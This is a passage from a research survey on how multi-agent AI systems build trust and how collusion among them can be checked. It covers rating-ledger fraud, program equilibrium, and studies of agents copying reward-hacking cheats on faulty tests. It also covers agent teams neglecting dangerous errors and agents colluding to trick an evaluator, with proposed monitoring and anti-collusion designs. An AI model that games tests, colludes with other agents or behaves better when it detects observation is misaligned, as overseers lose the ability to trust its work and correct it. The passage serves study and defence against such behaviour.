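Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public ledgers. More than 170,000 agents had registered by mid-May 2026, but only 3–15% of them, depending on the ledger, had a valid registration file and a live service. About 99% of ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers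 belonged to groups of accounts first funded from the same source. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a sign that one person was running many accounts, although shared funding does not prove it.

A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. Such a rating cost between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents, depending on the ledger. On the cheapest ledger, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating. A good record there is very weak evidence of past conduct, and losing it does an agent very little harm.

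*AgentCity* would make new identities expensive by requiring a registration deposit of 1,000 units. Agents would get the deposit back when they leave if they have no unfinished jobs. This works only if a job counts as unfinished until the last report on it has arrived, because otherwise an agent could cheat, leave and register again with the same money. Markets could also require proof of payment with each rating. This would make false ratings more expensive, but accounts with the same owner could still pay each other and lose only the transaction fees.

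In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) ask when a modified agent becomes a new one. A developer might change 1% of a model's parameters and claim the result is a new agent with a clean record. Attaching the record to the company that runs the agent avoids this question and gives the company a reason to supervise all its agents.

### Agents that read each other's code

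Agents would not need reports about the past if each could check in advance what the other was going to do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit computer programs that play for them and can read each other. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program has the same text and otherwise defects. Both then earn π. A player that submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 0, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the players meet only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against the others' harshest punishment.

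This equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space would defect against each other. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate, although each seems to need the other's decision first. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything about what the other program will do if it is a large neural network.

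They build on a program that runs the other one instead. In Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, the program cooperates without looking with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without looking and the chain ends. A program that always defects earns π + g with probability ε and 0 otherwise. This is no better than cooperating if ε(π + g) ≤ π, or

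1 − ε ≥ g/(π + g).

This is the threshold from the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of δ. The simulations replace earlier rounds, and Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. With π = 2 and g = 8, ε can be at most 0.2, so each decision takes at least four simulations on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random numbers, which determine when they stop.

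Simulation works in principle for neural networks, but there are several practical obstacles:

- Developers usually keep their models' weights secret, so a rival's agent cannot run a copy.
- A language model's choice can depend even on the formatting of its instructions, so a simulation would have to reproduce the real situation very closely.
- A model might recognise the simulation and behave better in it.
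- The other side must show that the model it disclosed is the one it is actually running.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies whether agents that can read each other's parameters learn to cooperate. In its basic model, an agent's probability of cooperating depends on its own parameter plus γ times the other's. Two selfish learners that start near an even chance of cooperating move towards cooperation if γ exceeds (g + s)/(2π + g + s), where g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, s is the loss from cooperating with a defector, and π is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With s = 1, the threshold is 1/3 in the standard example and 0.69 when g = 8. Small neural networks that started with enough sensitivity to each other reached cooperation, but those that started with none did not reliably do so. Even full access to another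 agent's parameters may therefore not be enough to produce cooperation.

A more practical option is for agents to exchange short programs written for one deal. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote such programs and adapted them to their opponents' code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about that code. For example, a program could release a payment only after the data had passed an agreed test. Both sides could read the program without seeing the models that wrote it, but it would bind them only in the actions it controls.

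### Cheating that spreads before the check arrives

The formulas so far treat each agent as deciding for itself whether to cheat, but agents in a team also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 4% when the record contained only honest work to 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat as accepted.

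Correcting the record later gave weak protection. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered a lot. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already shown the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had not labelled the cheat.

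Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

A late check may therefore find many cheaters where a prompt one would have found only one, and punishing the first may not deter the rest. Pooled reviews make this worse if other agents can see the unchecked work. Designers can hide work from other agents until it passes a check, and decide on penalties later. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but has not tested whether removing rejected work stops the spread of cheating. Hiding work also delays teammates, who cannot build on it until it is released.

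Replacing agents that have seen a cheat may help as well. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

The results may not apply to every model or kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

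### Problems that nobody owns

A check can also fail because no agent takes responsibility for acting on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

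Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, and 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7. Teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer of its dangerous errors and were less likely to fix the ones they found. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. These behaviours accounted for less of the difference in a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

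Letting agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it. The lead restored testing and repair, while the written statement seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

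When a check is late, agents can still take a long time to act after the report arrives. The finished product may also be dangerous even if each part passes its own check. Teams should therefore decide in advance which agent will examine the finished product, and give that agent the power to correct or stop the work. If a team has several principals, they would also have to agree on whose agent does this. The teams in the study shared one goal, so agents with competing employers might be even more willing to leave a problem to others.

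A log of messages does not show who was responsible for unfinished work. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore link each claim of progress to a task, a responsible agent and current evidence. In tests with real language models, final performance was 31 percentage points higher when their system checked these links during the work than when it only recorded them. The researchers assume that agents do not act strategically, so the system might be less useful against an agent that deliberately shifts blame.

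### When the cooperation is unwanted

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they also help agents collude against users or overseers. Fast, accurate logs let the members of a price cartel see who has undercut the others, and lasting identities let them punish the culprit. If two agents have to check each other's work, both may do better by approving everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the harmful outcome. In their simulations, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more collusion they could sustain.

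Idowu and colleagues list the tools people use against collusion and suggest versions for AI agents. The last column of the table relates each tool to the quantities in a repeated game.

| Tool | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Effect on colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | EU fines of €2.93 billion for a cartel of truck makers | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | Collusion is worth less |
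| Leniency and whistleblowing | The truck maker that confessed first avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity or rewards for agents that report | Betrayal is worth more |
| Monitoring and audits | Automatic checks of bids in electricity markets | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Outsiders detect collusion more often |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on announcing future prices | Delayed or combined feedback, changing identities | Colluders learn of betrayal later and cannot tell who did it |
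| Governance | Rotation of regulators' staff | Independent oversight, rotation of models and partners | Relationships are shorter |

Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals together, and some may work less well than they appear to. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, for example, kept most of their collusive profits when they had no data on each other's output. Delay weakens a cartel that has accurate information, but if the information is noisy, releasing several periods' results together can help very patient colluders, as it helps honest partners. Combining the results of many agents is safer because it hides which agent broke the collusive agreement.

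Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee for breaking up a cartel of sellers. A market operator promises to make up the income that the first seller to cut its price would lose if the others retaliated. The threat of retaliation then no longer deters price cuts. Since every seller expects the others to cut prices too, the cartel should collapse without the operator having to pay anything.

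Removing the prospect of future cooperation does not prevent all collusion. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and METR on the Hugging Face incidents, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They could not collect a reward afterwards, so the threat of losing future cooperation does not explain their behaviour.

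### Who should see the reports, and when

Designers can reduce the conflict by giving different parties different information. An overseer acting for the principals should receive the full log immediately. A trading partner needs to know promptly whether the other side kept their deal, but not what prices it charges others. Members of a team should see one another's work only after it has passed a check. Agents that check each other should not communicate freely or be paired repeatedly, and they should probably run on different models.

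An overseer could keep one lasting record for each agent's owner, while the agent appears to others under a new name in every transaction. Colluding agents would then find it hard to recognise and punish a member that had betrayed them. Honest agents would also be unable to punish cheaters by refusing to deal with them again, so they would have to rely on deposits, which the overseer can take from a cheater without revealing its identity.

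This gives the overseer a great deal of power and makes it an attractive target. If the overseer is itself an AI system, it might join the collusion, so its own decisions need independent review.

The overseer also has to know which kinds of cooperation are wanted. Two purchasing agents that share a delivery truck save their principals money without harming anyone. If they also agree on the highest price either will pay a supplier, they form a cartel. Their logs may show the same regular exchange of messages in both cases. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and doubt that a universal test can solve it. Principals and regulators would therefore have to specify which agreements the agents may make before an overseer could judge whether a report showed a breach.
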